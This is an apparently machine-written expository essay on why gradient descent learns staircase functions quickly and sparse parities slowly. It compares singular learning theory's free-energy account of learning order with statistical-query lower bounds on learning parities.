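# Sparse parities, staircase functions and the order in which gradient descent learns

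## Boolean functions, gradient training and the two costs of learning

Sparse parities and staircase functions both take strings of bits as input. A sparse parity is the product of a few of the bits, each written as +1 or −1. A staircase function is a sum of such products in which each new product adds one bit to those already present. Machine learning theorists use both to study gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights that lower the error. The functions are simple enough to analyse in detail, yet they reproduce a puzzling feature of larger-scale training, in which the error can stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly.

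These functions also make it easy to separate two costs of learning: the number of examples that contain enough information to identify the function, and the work a training procedure does before it finds the function. In principle, a few dozen examples can be enough to single out a sparse parity from millions of candidates, but gradient descent can need a number of steps that grows as a high power of the input length. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, writing that a simple predictor may well exist while the learning procedure lacks access to the statistics that would identify it. This gap matters for the common claim that neural networks learn simple things first, and for singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that explains the order of learning by a quantity called the free energy.

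### Functions of bits as sums of monomials

The input is a string of d bits, x1 to xd, each equal to +1 or −1. It is drawn uniformly at random from the 2^d possible strings, which is the same as flipping a fair coin independently for each bit. A monomial is a product of some of the bits, such as x2 or x1x3x7. The product of no bits is also a monomial, equal to 1. Squares never appear, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. A monomial equals +1 if an even number of its bits are −1, and −1 if the number is odd, which is why it is also called a parity. Programmers know it as exclusive-or (XOR).

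Every function on these strings is a weighted sum of monomials, in exactly one way. An example that O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, works through is the maximum of two bits, which equals −1 when both bits are −1 and +1 otherwise. The expression (1 − x1)/2 · (1 − x2)/2 equals 1 when both bits are −1 and 0 on the other three inputs, so it acts as a switch for that one case:

max(x1, x2) = 1 − 2 · (1 − x1)/2 · (1 − x2)/2 = ½ + ½x1 + ½x2 − ½x1x2

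The same construction works for any function on any number of bits. We write one switch for each input string, multiply it by the function's value there, add the products and expand the brackets. The expansion is unique because a function on d bits is a list of 2^d values and there are exactly 2^d monomials to build it from. The theorem also holds for functions with arbitrary real values. A function's support is the set of bits it depends on.

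Two different monomials are uncorrelated when the bits are fair coin flips. For example, the product of z1z2 and z1z2z3 is z1²z2²z3, which equals z3 and averages to zero. In any other pair, the shared bits also square to 1, and at least one unshared bit remains, so the average is again zero. Two monomials that agree on all but one of their bits are therefore as uncorrelated as two with no bit in common. This depends on the coins being fair. If each bit were +1 three times out of four, z3 would average ½, and so would the product of z1z2 and z1z2z3.

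The weight of a monomial in a function is therefore the average of the function times the monomial. For the maximum and x1x2, the four products are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −½, which matches the expansion. The weight is a correlation, so, as Zhao points out, one can estimate it from examples. The squares of the weights add up to the average of the squared function (Parseval's theorem). For the maximum, the sum is four times ¼, or 1, as expected, since the function's values are all +1 or −1.

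### Two functions of four bits

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, set two functions side by side:

- the parity z1z2z3z4
- the staircase z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4

Here z1 to z4 stand for four of the d input bits, and the learner does not know which four. The other d − 4 bits have no effect on the label. With d = 100 there are 3,921,225 possible parities, one for each choice of four positions. In the staircase the four bits play different roles, so their order also matters, which gives 24 times as many candidates, about 94 million.

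The parity outputs +1 or −1, and the staircase outputs even numbers from −4 to 4. By the sum-of-squares rule, their average squared values are 1 and 4, which are also the mean squared errors of a predictor that always outputs 0. On the staircase, a predictor that learns only z1 reduces the error to 3, and adding z1z2 reduces it to 2. The parity has only one monomial, so a predictor can't reduce its error by learning a smaller one first.

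In other respects the two functions look equally hard. A linear method fixes a list of features in advance and fits only their weights. For either function, the number of samples or features such a method needs grows at least as fast as d⁴, because this growth rate depends only on the largest number of bits in any monomial. In an earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property*, the same three researchers, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), used three-bit versions of the pair, for which linear methods face the same d³ bound, and asked whether the functions are also equivalent for neural networks.

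### The network and its training

The network in most of this work has two layers of weights:

f(x) = a1σ(w1·x + b1) + … + aMσ(wM·x + bM)

Each of the M terms is a hidden unit. It multiplies each input bit by its own weight, adds the results and an offset b, and passes the sum through a fixed curved function σ, such as a sigmoid. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Without the curve, the output would be linear in the bits and could not represent even z1z2. In the training procedure that the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues analyses, every first-layer weight starts at +1/√d or −1/√d at random, so the weights on the four relevant bits start out the same size as the rest. By the end of successful training, those weights have grown large and the others have stayed close to their starting values.

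The random, symmetric start is part of how the problem is defined. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) restricts its results to networks with this sort of regularity because earlier work had shown that purpose-built networks can emulate essentially any efficient learning algorithm. A result about such a network would mostly be a result about the algorithm its designer had built into it.

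Training lowers the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where y is the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates from a few examples which way the loss slopes and moves every weight a small distance downhill. In online SGD each step uses a fresh example, or a fresh batch of them, and never returns to it. Up to a constant factor, a step changes the weight of hidden unit j on input bit xi by

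η · (y − f(x)) · aj · σ′(wj·x + bj) · xi

where η is the step size and σ′ the slope of σ. The label y enters only as a factor multiplying some function of the input. Over many steps the average of such products decides where the weights go, and the weights in the monomial expansion are averages of the same kind. This is the reason for describing the target as a sum of monomials in the first place.

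A plateau is a stretch of training over which the loss hardly changes. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parities. In almost all of them, the loss dropped rapidly after a long period without apparent progress. A common cause of plateaus is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the slope is zero although the loss is not at a minimum. It is like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises on two sides and falls away on the other two.

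A toy model with only two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Let the output be uv and the target 1, so that the loss is (1 − uv)². At the saddle point u = v = 0, the slope is zero and the loss is 1. If training starts nearby, at u = v = 0.01, with a step size of 0.01, each step at first enlarges both weights by about 2%. After about 115 steps the weights reach 0.1, and the loss has fallen only from 0.9998 to 0.98. The next 150 steps or so reduce it to about 0.04. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle makes the flat part about three times as long but doesn't slow the drop that follows. Larger networks can pass several saddle points in succession. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this pattern for training that starts from small weights. According to the paper, proofs exist for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but the full course of training in deeper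 networks remains an open problem.

### Samples, steps and arithmetic

The time it takes to learn a function can be measured in at least three ways: the number of examples the training procedure uses (n), the number of updates it makes to the weights (t), or the total number of arithmetic operations. Papers on this subject switch freely between these measures, and it is easy to misread a result by mistaking one for another.

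| Training procedure | Samples | Steps | Arithmetic, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD, one example per step | t | t | M · d · t |
| Online SGD, batches of B examples | B · t | t | B · M · d · t |
| Repeated passes over a fixed set of n examples, in batches of B | n | t | B · M · d · t |

In online SGD, the number of samples grows with the number of steps, and the two are equal when each step uses one example. Each step computes a derivative for each of the d weights of every hidden unit, so for a network of fixed width, the number of arithmetic operations has one more factor of d than the number of steps. For example, a network with 300 hidden units and 100-bit inputs has 30,000 first-layer weights, so a million one-example steps use tens of billions of multiplications.

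Larger batches can reduce the number of training steps by using more examples in each step. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a parity of k bits in a number of steps that does not depend on d, provided that the batch size grows as a power of d whose exponent is proportional to k. The total number of examples is therefore still very large. Repeated passes over a fixed set of examples have the opposite effect, increasing the number of steps without using any new examples.

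So the sample count of online SGD measures computation. Even if it uses a million examples to learn a parity, the parity may not need that many, because a procedure with unlimited computing time could try every candidate parity on a small set of examples and keep the one that fits.

### Which of the two is simpler?

According to the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues, online SGD with one example per step learns the staircase in roughly d steps and the parity in roughly d³. For 100 bits, that is about a hundred steps against a million, ignoring constants. In the 2021 paper, Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, on the ten-bit versions of both functions with d = 30. It learned the staircase to nearly zero error and made no progress on the parity. There are about 30 million possible parities on ten of 30 bits, so that failure is to be expected, and a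 single failed run doesn't establish a rate. The success on the staircase is more surprising because its last term is the same parity, so a network that fits the staircase has also fitted the parity, along with nine other monomials.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training proceeds from simple to complex. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) defend a version of that idea for several types of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, where "simple" explicitly means expressible with few hidden units. Other researchers use the word for other properties, such as low frequencies or few linear pieces, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the notions in the literature are not equivalent. On the crudest measures, the four-bit parity is no more complex than the staircase, and arguably less. It has one monomial,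 while the staircase has four. With d = 100, specifying the parity takes about 22 bits and specifying the staircase takes about 27.

Both functions depend on four bits. Why does gradient descent take so much longer to learn one of them, and how does this affect the claim that networks learn simple things first?

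## What the free-energy account says about learning order

Singular learning theory measures the simplicity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. The number of examples determines how much simplicity counts relative to accuracy. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed the theory to describe Bayesian inference, which involves no gradient descent. Experiments support the conjecture that gradient descent goes through similar stages.

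### The posterior and the free energy

Bayesian inference never settles on one setting of the weights. It keeps a probability for every setting w, beginning with a prior φ(w), often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Every new example multiplies the probability of w by the probability that a network with those weights gives to the example, and a rescaling then brings the total back to 1. After n examples the result is the posterior:

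p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)) / Z

Here L(w) is the loss, the average negative log probability that w gives to the examples. All logarithms in this section are natural. Adding Gaussian noise to a network's output turns the network into a probability model. If the noise has variance 1, L is half the mean squared error plus a constant that doesn't depend on w.

Z is the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)) over all settings, and the free energy is F = −log Z. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, and splits the free energy into two parts:

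F = n × (average loss under the posterior) + (divergence of the posterior from the prior)

So F is low when the network fits the data well without the posterior having to move far from the prior. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives an approximation:

F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The setting w₀ is the best one available, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, so its term vanishes. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 multiplies n by 100 but only doubles log n. Accuracy therefore matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples grows.

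### What λ measures

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, introduce λ using the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so when λ is small, many nearly optimal settings remain under a strict tolerance.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is w² in one case and w⁴ in the other. Both losses have their minimum at w = 0, but w⁴ is much flatter near that point.

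| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range with loss below ε | 2ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/4) |
| The same width for ε = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| λ | ½ | ¼ |
| Integral of exp(−n·loss) | 1.77 / n^(1/2) | 1.81 / n^(1/4) |
| Minus the log of that integral | ½ log n − 0.57 | ¼ log n − 0.59 |

The last row is the free energy under a flat prior of height 1. It has the form of Watanabe's formula with zero loss at the minimum. At n = 10,000 the two integrals are about 0.018 and 0.18. If one network had both valleys, the posterior would put about ten times as much probability on the flat one, although both fit the data perfectly.

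Furman and Lau show that the coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves. This is half a bit for a loss of w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. If the loss is a sum of squares in D directions, λ is D/2, or half the number of parameters that the data determines. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ, and neural networks have many of them. For example, if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the loss. The number of such directions differs from one solution to another, so λ is a local quantity.

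The exact value of λ is known for few networks, so researchers usually estimate it. They start from the trained weights, take noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started, and record how far the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a small λ. Furman and Lau tested this method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where a theorem gives the exact value, and the estimates agreed with it. No such check exists for language models. In Filan's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, said he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute values.

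### How the posterior moves from one solution to another

The formula also applies to separate regions of the weights, each surrounding one kind of solution. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), where F is now the free energy of that region, approximately n·L + λ log n + c. Suppose region B fits better than region A but has a larger λ. The posterior then puts more probability on B than on A once

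n(L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n + (c_B − c_A)

The critical sample size is the value of n at which the two sides are equal. The shift around it, called a Bayesian phase transition, is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy, so a free-energy difference of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1. If the constants are equal, the crossing comes where n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states an equivalent condition.

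The constants often differ. Part of c is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the prior, which can be large when there are many possible solutions. For example, a prior that treats all input positions alike gives the same share to each of the 3.9 million four-bit parities on 100 bits, so c is at least 15.2 for each. That is more than the complexity term in many small examples. The constant does not change with n, so it stops mattering as n goes to infinity, but it grows with d and can determine when the crossing happens in problems with many input bits.

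Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, reach a similar conclusion without using λ. They start from the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the prior has an output closely aligned with the target. The posterior can favour such networks only once the data outweighs this small prior probability. The number of examples needed is therefore at least the negative logarithm of that probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level and on the error of a random network.

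The constant also depends on how steep the valley is. If the loss is 0.05w² instead of w², λ is still ½, but the wider valley lowers the constant in the table from −0.57 to −2.07.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the account on a network small enough that λ can be worked out by hand. The network must reconstruct six input numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, from two hidden units. Each input has a bias and two weights, which form an arrow in the plane, so there are 18 parameters. In good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. Each input has its own corner in the hexagon, but in the pentagon the network ignores one input.

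For both the hexagon and the pentagon, λ is half the number of parameters that the solution fixes. The hexagon leaves only a rotation of the whole figure free, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the unused arrow and its bias free within limits, which is three more parameters, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The losses are 0.04819 for the hexagon and 0.06874 for the pentagon.

The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon when n is small and the hexagon when n is large. For the constants, Chen and colleagues used only the height of the prior at each solution. The hexagon has longer arrows, which are less probable under a bell-curve prior, and this raises its constant by 2.75 relative to the pentagon's. The crossing then satisfies

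0.02055 · n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and the solution is n = 601. They also drew samples from the posterior directly with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Averaged over ten datasets for each n, the samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700.

The agreement looks impressive, but the calculation has a slip in it. The losses 0.06874 and 0.04819 are full squared errors, whereas the probability model in the paper has a factor of one half in front of the squared error. By the paper's description, the sampler used that model too. The loss difference per example should then be 0.01028, and the crossing moves:

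| Loss difference per example | Difference in constants | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055 (as published) | 2.75 | 601 |
| 0.01028 (with the half) | 2.75 | about 1,317 |
| 0.01028 | 0 | about 1,010 |
| 0.01028 | −3 | about 650 |

The sampler may have run without the factor of one half, in which case the published match stands. Otherwise the constants must favour the hexagon by about 3, whereas the published estimate favours the pentagon by nearly that much. The estimate could be wrong in this way because it leaves out two effects. First, the pentagon region requires the sixth arrow to be short and its bias to be negative. A random draw from the prior satisfies this perhaps one time in twenty or less, which adds about 3 to the pentagon's constant. Second, the hexagon's constant would be lower if the loss is shallow in the hexagon's three extra directions. Chen and colleagues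 computed neither effect, and they write that these lower-order terms are not well understood.

The sampling shows that the switch happens and that it goes from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. It is much weaker evidence that the formula can calculate the critical sample size, since the constants alone can change the answer by a factor of two. The sampler also had trouble at n = 4,000, where most of its random walks started in a poorer region and rarely left it.

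### Training the same network

Chen and colleagues then trained this network with SGD. Some runs started at a square, a deliberately poor solution, with a little noise added, and made 4,500 passes over a fixed set of 1,000 examples. Another 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. In both experiments the loss stayed level for long stretches, at values matching the known losses of the polygons and their variants, and dropped quickly in between. The estimated λ jumped up with each drop.

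Both starting points are atypical of training and put the network near solutions that also appear in the posterior. Fewer than a third of the 30 runs that began at a noisy square made any transition. For the most degenerate squares, the estimator returned negative values of λ, which are impossible, so only the ordering of those estimates is meaningful.

Based on these runs, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior has a phase transition between the same two solutions at some sample size, called the antecedent. They stress that the two kinds of transition don't have to go together. They don't expect the converse to hold either, since a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions lie far apart or a high ridge of loss separates them. The switch from pentagon to hexagon, for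 example, never appeared in their SGD runs, although they allow that it may just be very improbable at each step. Their check was inconclusive for two of the transitions between types of square, because the crossings fall at such small n that the constants could remove them.

If the constants are negligible, any two solutions have a critical sample size when one has lower loss and higher λ than the other. The hypothesis then predicts only that λ rises each time the loss drops from one plateau to the next. The experiments could have contradicted this prediction and did not, but it does not specify when the transitions happen.

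The definition of a transition is also loose. Chen and colleagues count a transition when two regions swap places in the ranking by probability, even if a third region outranks both. One sequence in their SGD runs ends with a move from the pentagon to a variant in which the network outputs a small constant for the ignored input. This variant has loss 0.06180 and λ = 8.5, so it is as complex as the hexagon and less accurate. With the published constants, it is not the most probable region at any n. It overtakes the plain pentagon at n ≈ 1,600 by the published method and n ≈ 3,500 with the half included. The SGD runs made this move with 1,000 examples, when the plain pentagon still ranks higher under the formula.

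The paper contains one test of order. If the posterior makes the same transitions as training, in the same sequence, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The transition to the pentagon reduces the loss by 0.018 per unit, and the next, to the variant, by 0.005. These values fit the prediction, but the sequence is short and the network is very small.

### Tests on larger networks

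Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One, with about 3 million weights, learned to predict text. They divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve levelled off, then looked for changes in what the network did. In the first 900 steps the language model learned which token tends to follow which. It learned common longer phrases by step 6,500, and by step 17,000 it had built the circuit that lets it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The stages found from λ alone mostly coincided with changes like these, including some that barely show in the loss.

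However, λ fell while the language model was building the first part of that circuit. It also fell over a long stretch of training in the other transformer, which had learned to solve regression problems. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy. But this gives a critical sample size only if the constants initially favoured the more complex solution. Hoogland and colleagues describe the Bayesian process as an analogy that motivated their method, and say that fully explaining the stages where λ falls is an open problem.

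A more demanding test is to predict which solution a network will hold, and when. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of examples, each generated by one of M hidden linear rules. A network can work out the rule from the examples using ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules it has never seen. Or it can memorise the M rules and pick the best match, which gives a lower loss on the training distribution but becomes more complex as M grows. They used the free energy formula to predict that networks would memorise directly when M is small, pass through ridge regression first when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a long time when M is large.

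For M between 16 and 128, the networks behaved this way, approaching ridge regression and later turning to memorising. The estimated λ of the memorising solution rose above that of ridge regression at around the values of M where this detour appeared. But from M = 362 upwards, the networks never left ridge regression, although the posterior must eventually move to the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but do not decide between them.

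*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to learning from rewards. It proves a version of Watanabe's formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. Elliott and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was often in the top-left corner of a grid. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped and λ jumped at each change. In the last phase λ drifted down again in every run, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The proof covers only the posterior, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to SGD is still open.

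### Three readings of the claim

These works support claims of quite different strength about the order of learning, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Reading A: as n grows, the posterior acquires structure in the order that the free energy sets.
- Reading B: every sudden change in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions behind it.
- Reading C: training acquires structures in the same order as the posterior, and at comparable sample counts.

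Reading A is the theory itself. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) states that the loss term competes with the complexity term, which can shift the posterior from one region to another as n increases. However, the formula holds for large n, and real crossings happen at finite n. Murfet told Filan that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the transitions, even in toy systems, which is why it matters that sampling showed the switch from pentagon to hexagon. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay or remove a transition.

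Reading B is the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues proposed and Elliott and colleagues restate as the motivation for their own predictions. Neither group claims to have proved it. Murfet, a co-author of both papers, called the move from the posterior to SGD "not a theoretically justified step". He said that SGD did seem to follow the posterior in the toy model, but that whether it does so elsewhere is "very unclear in general".

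None of these papers defends reading C as a general claim. The paper that introduced the antecedent hypothesis reports a counterexample, in which the posterior moves to the hexagon at a moderate sample size but training never reached it. Carroll and colleagues come a little closer when they propose that some "dynamic internal model selection" governs training and depends mainly on loss and λ, but they say its precise form is unknown. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) relates SGD to the posterior through the learning coefficient, but only for the long-run behaviour of training, not for the order of the earlier stages. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how a transformer learns to copy agrees with ordinary training only after runs that got stuck in poorer solutions are removed. Those are the runs in which training and the posterior differ, so the agreement gives little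 information about how often they do.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reading C. It models a transformer as a mixture of a memorising strategy and a generalising one, in proportions that follow a posterior as training goes on. The model matches the transformer's predictions almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. This is good evidence for describing training as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. But the model has three fitted parameters and considers only two strategies, both chosen in advance. Its measure of complexity also isn't λ, because it doesn't use the network's weights. Such a model can describe when a network switches between two strategies that are both within its reach, but it has no term for how long gradient descent takes to find a strategy, and with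 a sparse parity that search takes up nearly all of the training time.

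## Why a sparse parity needs few examples but many gradient steps

How long that search must take depends on how the learner can use its examples. A program that stores the examples and does exact arithmetic on them can find a three-bit parity in a fraction of a second. A learner that gets only averages over many examples, as gradient descent roughly does, can rule out only a few candidates at a time, even though the labels contain the same information.

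### Counting the candidates

Suppose the hidden parity uses k = 3 of d = 100 bits. There are 100 · 99 · 98 / 6 = 161,700 ways to choose three bits, so picking out the right one takes log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits of information. Each label is +1 or −1 and carries at most one bit, so 17 labels can't always identify the parity.

A few more examples are enough. Different monomials are uncorrelated, so a wrong candidate predicts each label correctly with probability ½ and matches the labels of all n random examples with probability 1/2^n. After 25 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates that match every label is 161,699 / 2^25 ≈ 0.005, so the chance that any remain is at most half a percent.

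In general, the number of examples needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, plus a small margin that depends on the acceptable chance of failure. There are at most d^k candidates, so the count grows like k log d, the order that Barak and colleagues give for the statistical limit. Increasing the input from a hundred bits to a million raises the number of examples only from 25 to 65.

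Noise in the labels raises the count without changing this order. Suppose noise flips each label with probability p. The true parity then gets some labels wrong, and the learner keeps the candidate that agrees with the most labels. An example can separate a wrong candidate from the true parity only if the two disagree on it, which happens half the time, and the label then sides with the true parity with probability 1 − p. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for unlikely runs of luck, limits the chance that the wrong candidate does at least as well to

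(½ + √(p(1 − p)))^n

For p = 0 this is 1/2^n again. If noise flips one label in ten, the same half-percent margin takes 78 examples, and if it flips four in ten, about 1,700. The count goes to infinity as p approaches ½, where the labels are random, but for any fixed p below ½ it grows only like k log d.

The staircase on three hidden bits, z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, has 100 · 99 · 98 = 970,200 candidates, because the order of the bits matters. Identifying one takes 19.9 bits of information, against 17.3 for the parity. The wrong candidates closest to the staircase also take slightly more examples to rule out. A candidate that has z1 and z3 right but another bit w in place of z2 differs from the true staircase by z1(z2 − w)(1 + z3), which is zero on three quarters of the inputs. Allowing for such near misses, about 35 examples reduce the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit the data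 to below 0.005. In this sense, the parity is slightly simpler than the staircase.

### Solving for the bits

Checking every candidate is easy for three hidden bits out of 100. A program can drop a wrong candidate at its first wrong prediction, which takes two examples on average, so the search takes about 320,000 checks. But the work grows much faster than the number of examples. For 20 hidden bits out of 1,000, 146 examples are enough to single out the right candidate, but there are about 3.4 × 10^41 candidates to try.

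If the labels contain no noise, there is a much faster way. Write 0 for a bit that equals +1 and 1 for a bit that equals −1. Multiplying signs then becomes adding zeros and ones modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Let si be 1 if input bit i belongs to the hidden parity and 0 if it doesn't. Every example is now a linear equation in the unknowns s1 to sd. With three input bits, for instance, the examples might be:

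| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 1 | s1 + s2 = 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | s2 + s3 = 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | s1 + s2 + s3 = 0 |

Adding the first and last equations gives s3 = 1. The second equation then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so the hidden parity is x1x3.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the parity. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) put the number of examples it needs at d plus a term of order log d, where d is the number of input bits. With d + 10 random examples, the chance that the equations have more than one solution is below one in a thousand, so 110 examples are almost always enough for 100 bits. Solving n equations in d unknowns takes on the order of n·d² operations, the figure used in the running-time analysis of *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities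 and Applications* (2026). For 110 examples and 100 bits, that is about a million single-bit operations, whether the parity depends on three bits or fifty.

Elimination needs more examples than trial and error. After 25 examples it has only 25 equations for 100 unknowns, and at least 2^75 subsets of the bits satisfy them all. Very probably only one of those subsets has three members, but elimination does not favor small subsets. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) studies a related fitting problem and lists as open whether its algorithm can be made attribute-efficient, which would mean bounding the size of the parity it returns in terms of the size of the smallest formula that fits.

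Noise does much more damage to elimination, because adding equations together also combines their errors. If noise flips each label with probability p, a sum of m labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^m. For p = 0.1 and m = 50 that is 0.500007, barely better than a coin flip. The examples still identify the parity, as the count of 78 shows, but elimination is no longer a quick way to find it.

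When the hidden subset can have any size, computer scientists call the noisy version learning parity with noise. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden subset with constant probability for all large d. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers expect the problem to stay hard even when noise flips only about one label in √d, and the best known algorithms for that case are far from polynomial time. The problem is easier when the hidden subset is sparse.

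For k hidden bits, a learner can estimate the correlation of the labels with every candidate, which takes time of order d^k. The best known algorithm takes d^(ck) for a constant c below 1. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) credits this algorithm to Valiant and states the conjecture that every algorithm needs an exponent at least proportional to k, even if it only has to tell whether the labels depend on the inputs at all. Barak and colleagues trace the conjecture to Alekhnovich in 2003 and list several cryptographic schemes that depend on it. It is still unproven, and the evidence for it is that many capable people have looked for a faster method without finding one.

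### Learning from averages

A different argument gives a limit that can be proved in a few lines, but it applies only to learners that work from averages. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within a stated tolerance τ of the average of q. The learner never sees an example, and the error can be anything within the tolerance. A correlational query is the special case q(x, y) = y·g(x), the label times a function of the input.

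When labels are +1 or −1, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones. Any query q(x, y) can then be written as q0(x) + y·q1(x), and the average of q0 doesn't depend on the hidden parity, so the learner can compute it without a query. Staircase functions have labels with more than two values, for which general queries can be stronger. This is why some changes to the loss function shorten training.

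The limit on parities follows in four steps:

1. The learner asks for the average of y·g(x), where g lies between −1 and 1. If the labels come from a parity, the true answer is the average of that parity times g, which is the parity's weight in the monomial expansion of g.
2. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of all the weights of g add up to the average of g², which is at most 1.
3. If m different parities have weights larger than τ in absolute value, their squares add up to more than mτ². So m is less than 1/τ².
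4. For every other parity the true answer is within τ of 0, so 0 is a valid reply. If the reply is always 0, each query rules out fewer than 1/τ² parities.

At τ = 0.1, one query rules out fewer than 100 of the 161,700 candidates, so a learner that must be certain needs at least about 1,600 queries. Using earlier replies to choose later queries doesn't help, because every reply is 0 until a query tests for the hidden parity. If the hidden parity is chosen at random, the probability that any of the first 160 queries tests for it is at most about 10%.

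The tolerance can be smaller than 0.1, but a more accurate answer requires more examples. An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ requires about 1/τ² examples. 1/τ² is also the limit on how many parities a query can detect.

| Tolerance τ | 1/τ² (examples per answer, and limit on parities caught) | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 40,425 |
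| 0.1 | 100 | 1,617 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 0.0025 | 160,000 | 2 |

If the learner uses fresh examples for each answer, it needs at least about 161,700 in total in every row, while 25 are enough to identify the parity. More accurate averages reduce the number of queries but not the total number of examples. The large-batch theorem of Barak and colleagues involves the same tradeoff, with few steps and a batch size that is a high power of d.

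The three-bit staircase has six times as many candidates as the three-bit parity but needs far fewer queries. The average of y·xi is 1 if xi is the first hidden bit, z1, and 0 otherwise, so at most 100 queries find z1. The averages of y·z1·xi then find z2 in at most 99 more, and another 98 at most find z3. The total is at most 297 queries, all with a tolerance just under a half. At the same tolerance, the parity takes at least 40,000 queries, because a guess with one or two of the three bits right gives an average of 0, the same as a guess with none right.

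### Minibatch gradients as queries

Up to the step size, each update to a first-layer weight is the batch average of (y − f(x))·g(x), where f is the network and g is a function of the input. This equals the average of y·g(x) minus the average of f(x)·g(x). The second average can be computed without labels, so all the update's information about the hidden parity comes from the first. The first average answers a correlational query, with a sampling error of about 1/√B for a batch of B examples.

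The proof also shows how weak the signal in such an average usually is. The squared weights of g add up to at most 1 over all parities, so their mean over the 161,700 candidates is at most 1/161,700, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0025. With batches of 100 examples, the noise is about 0.1, or 40 times as large. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of batches, so it takes about 1,600 batches to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, the same number as before and for the same reason.

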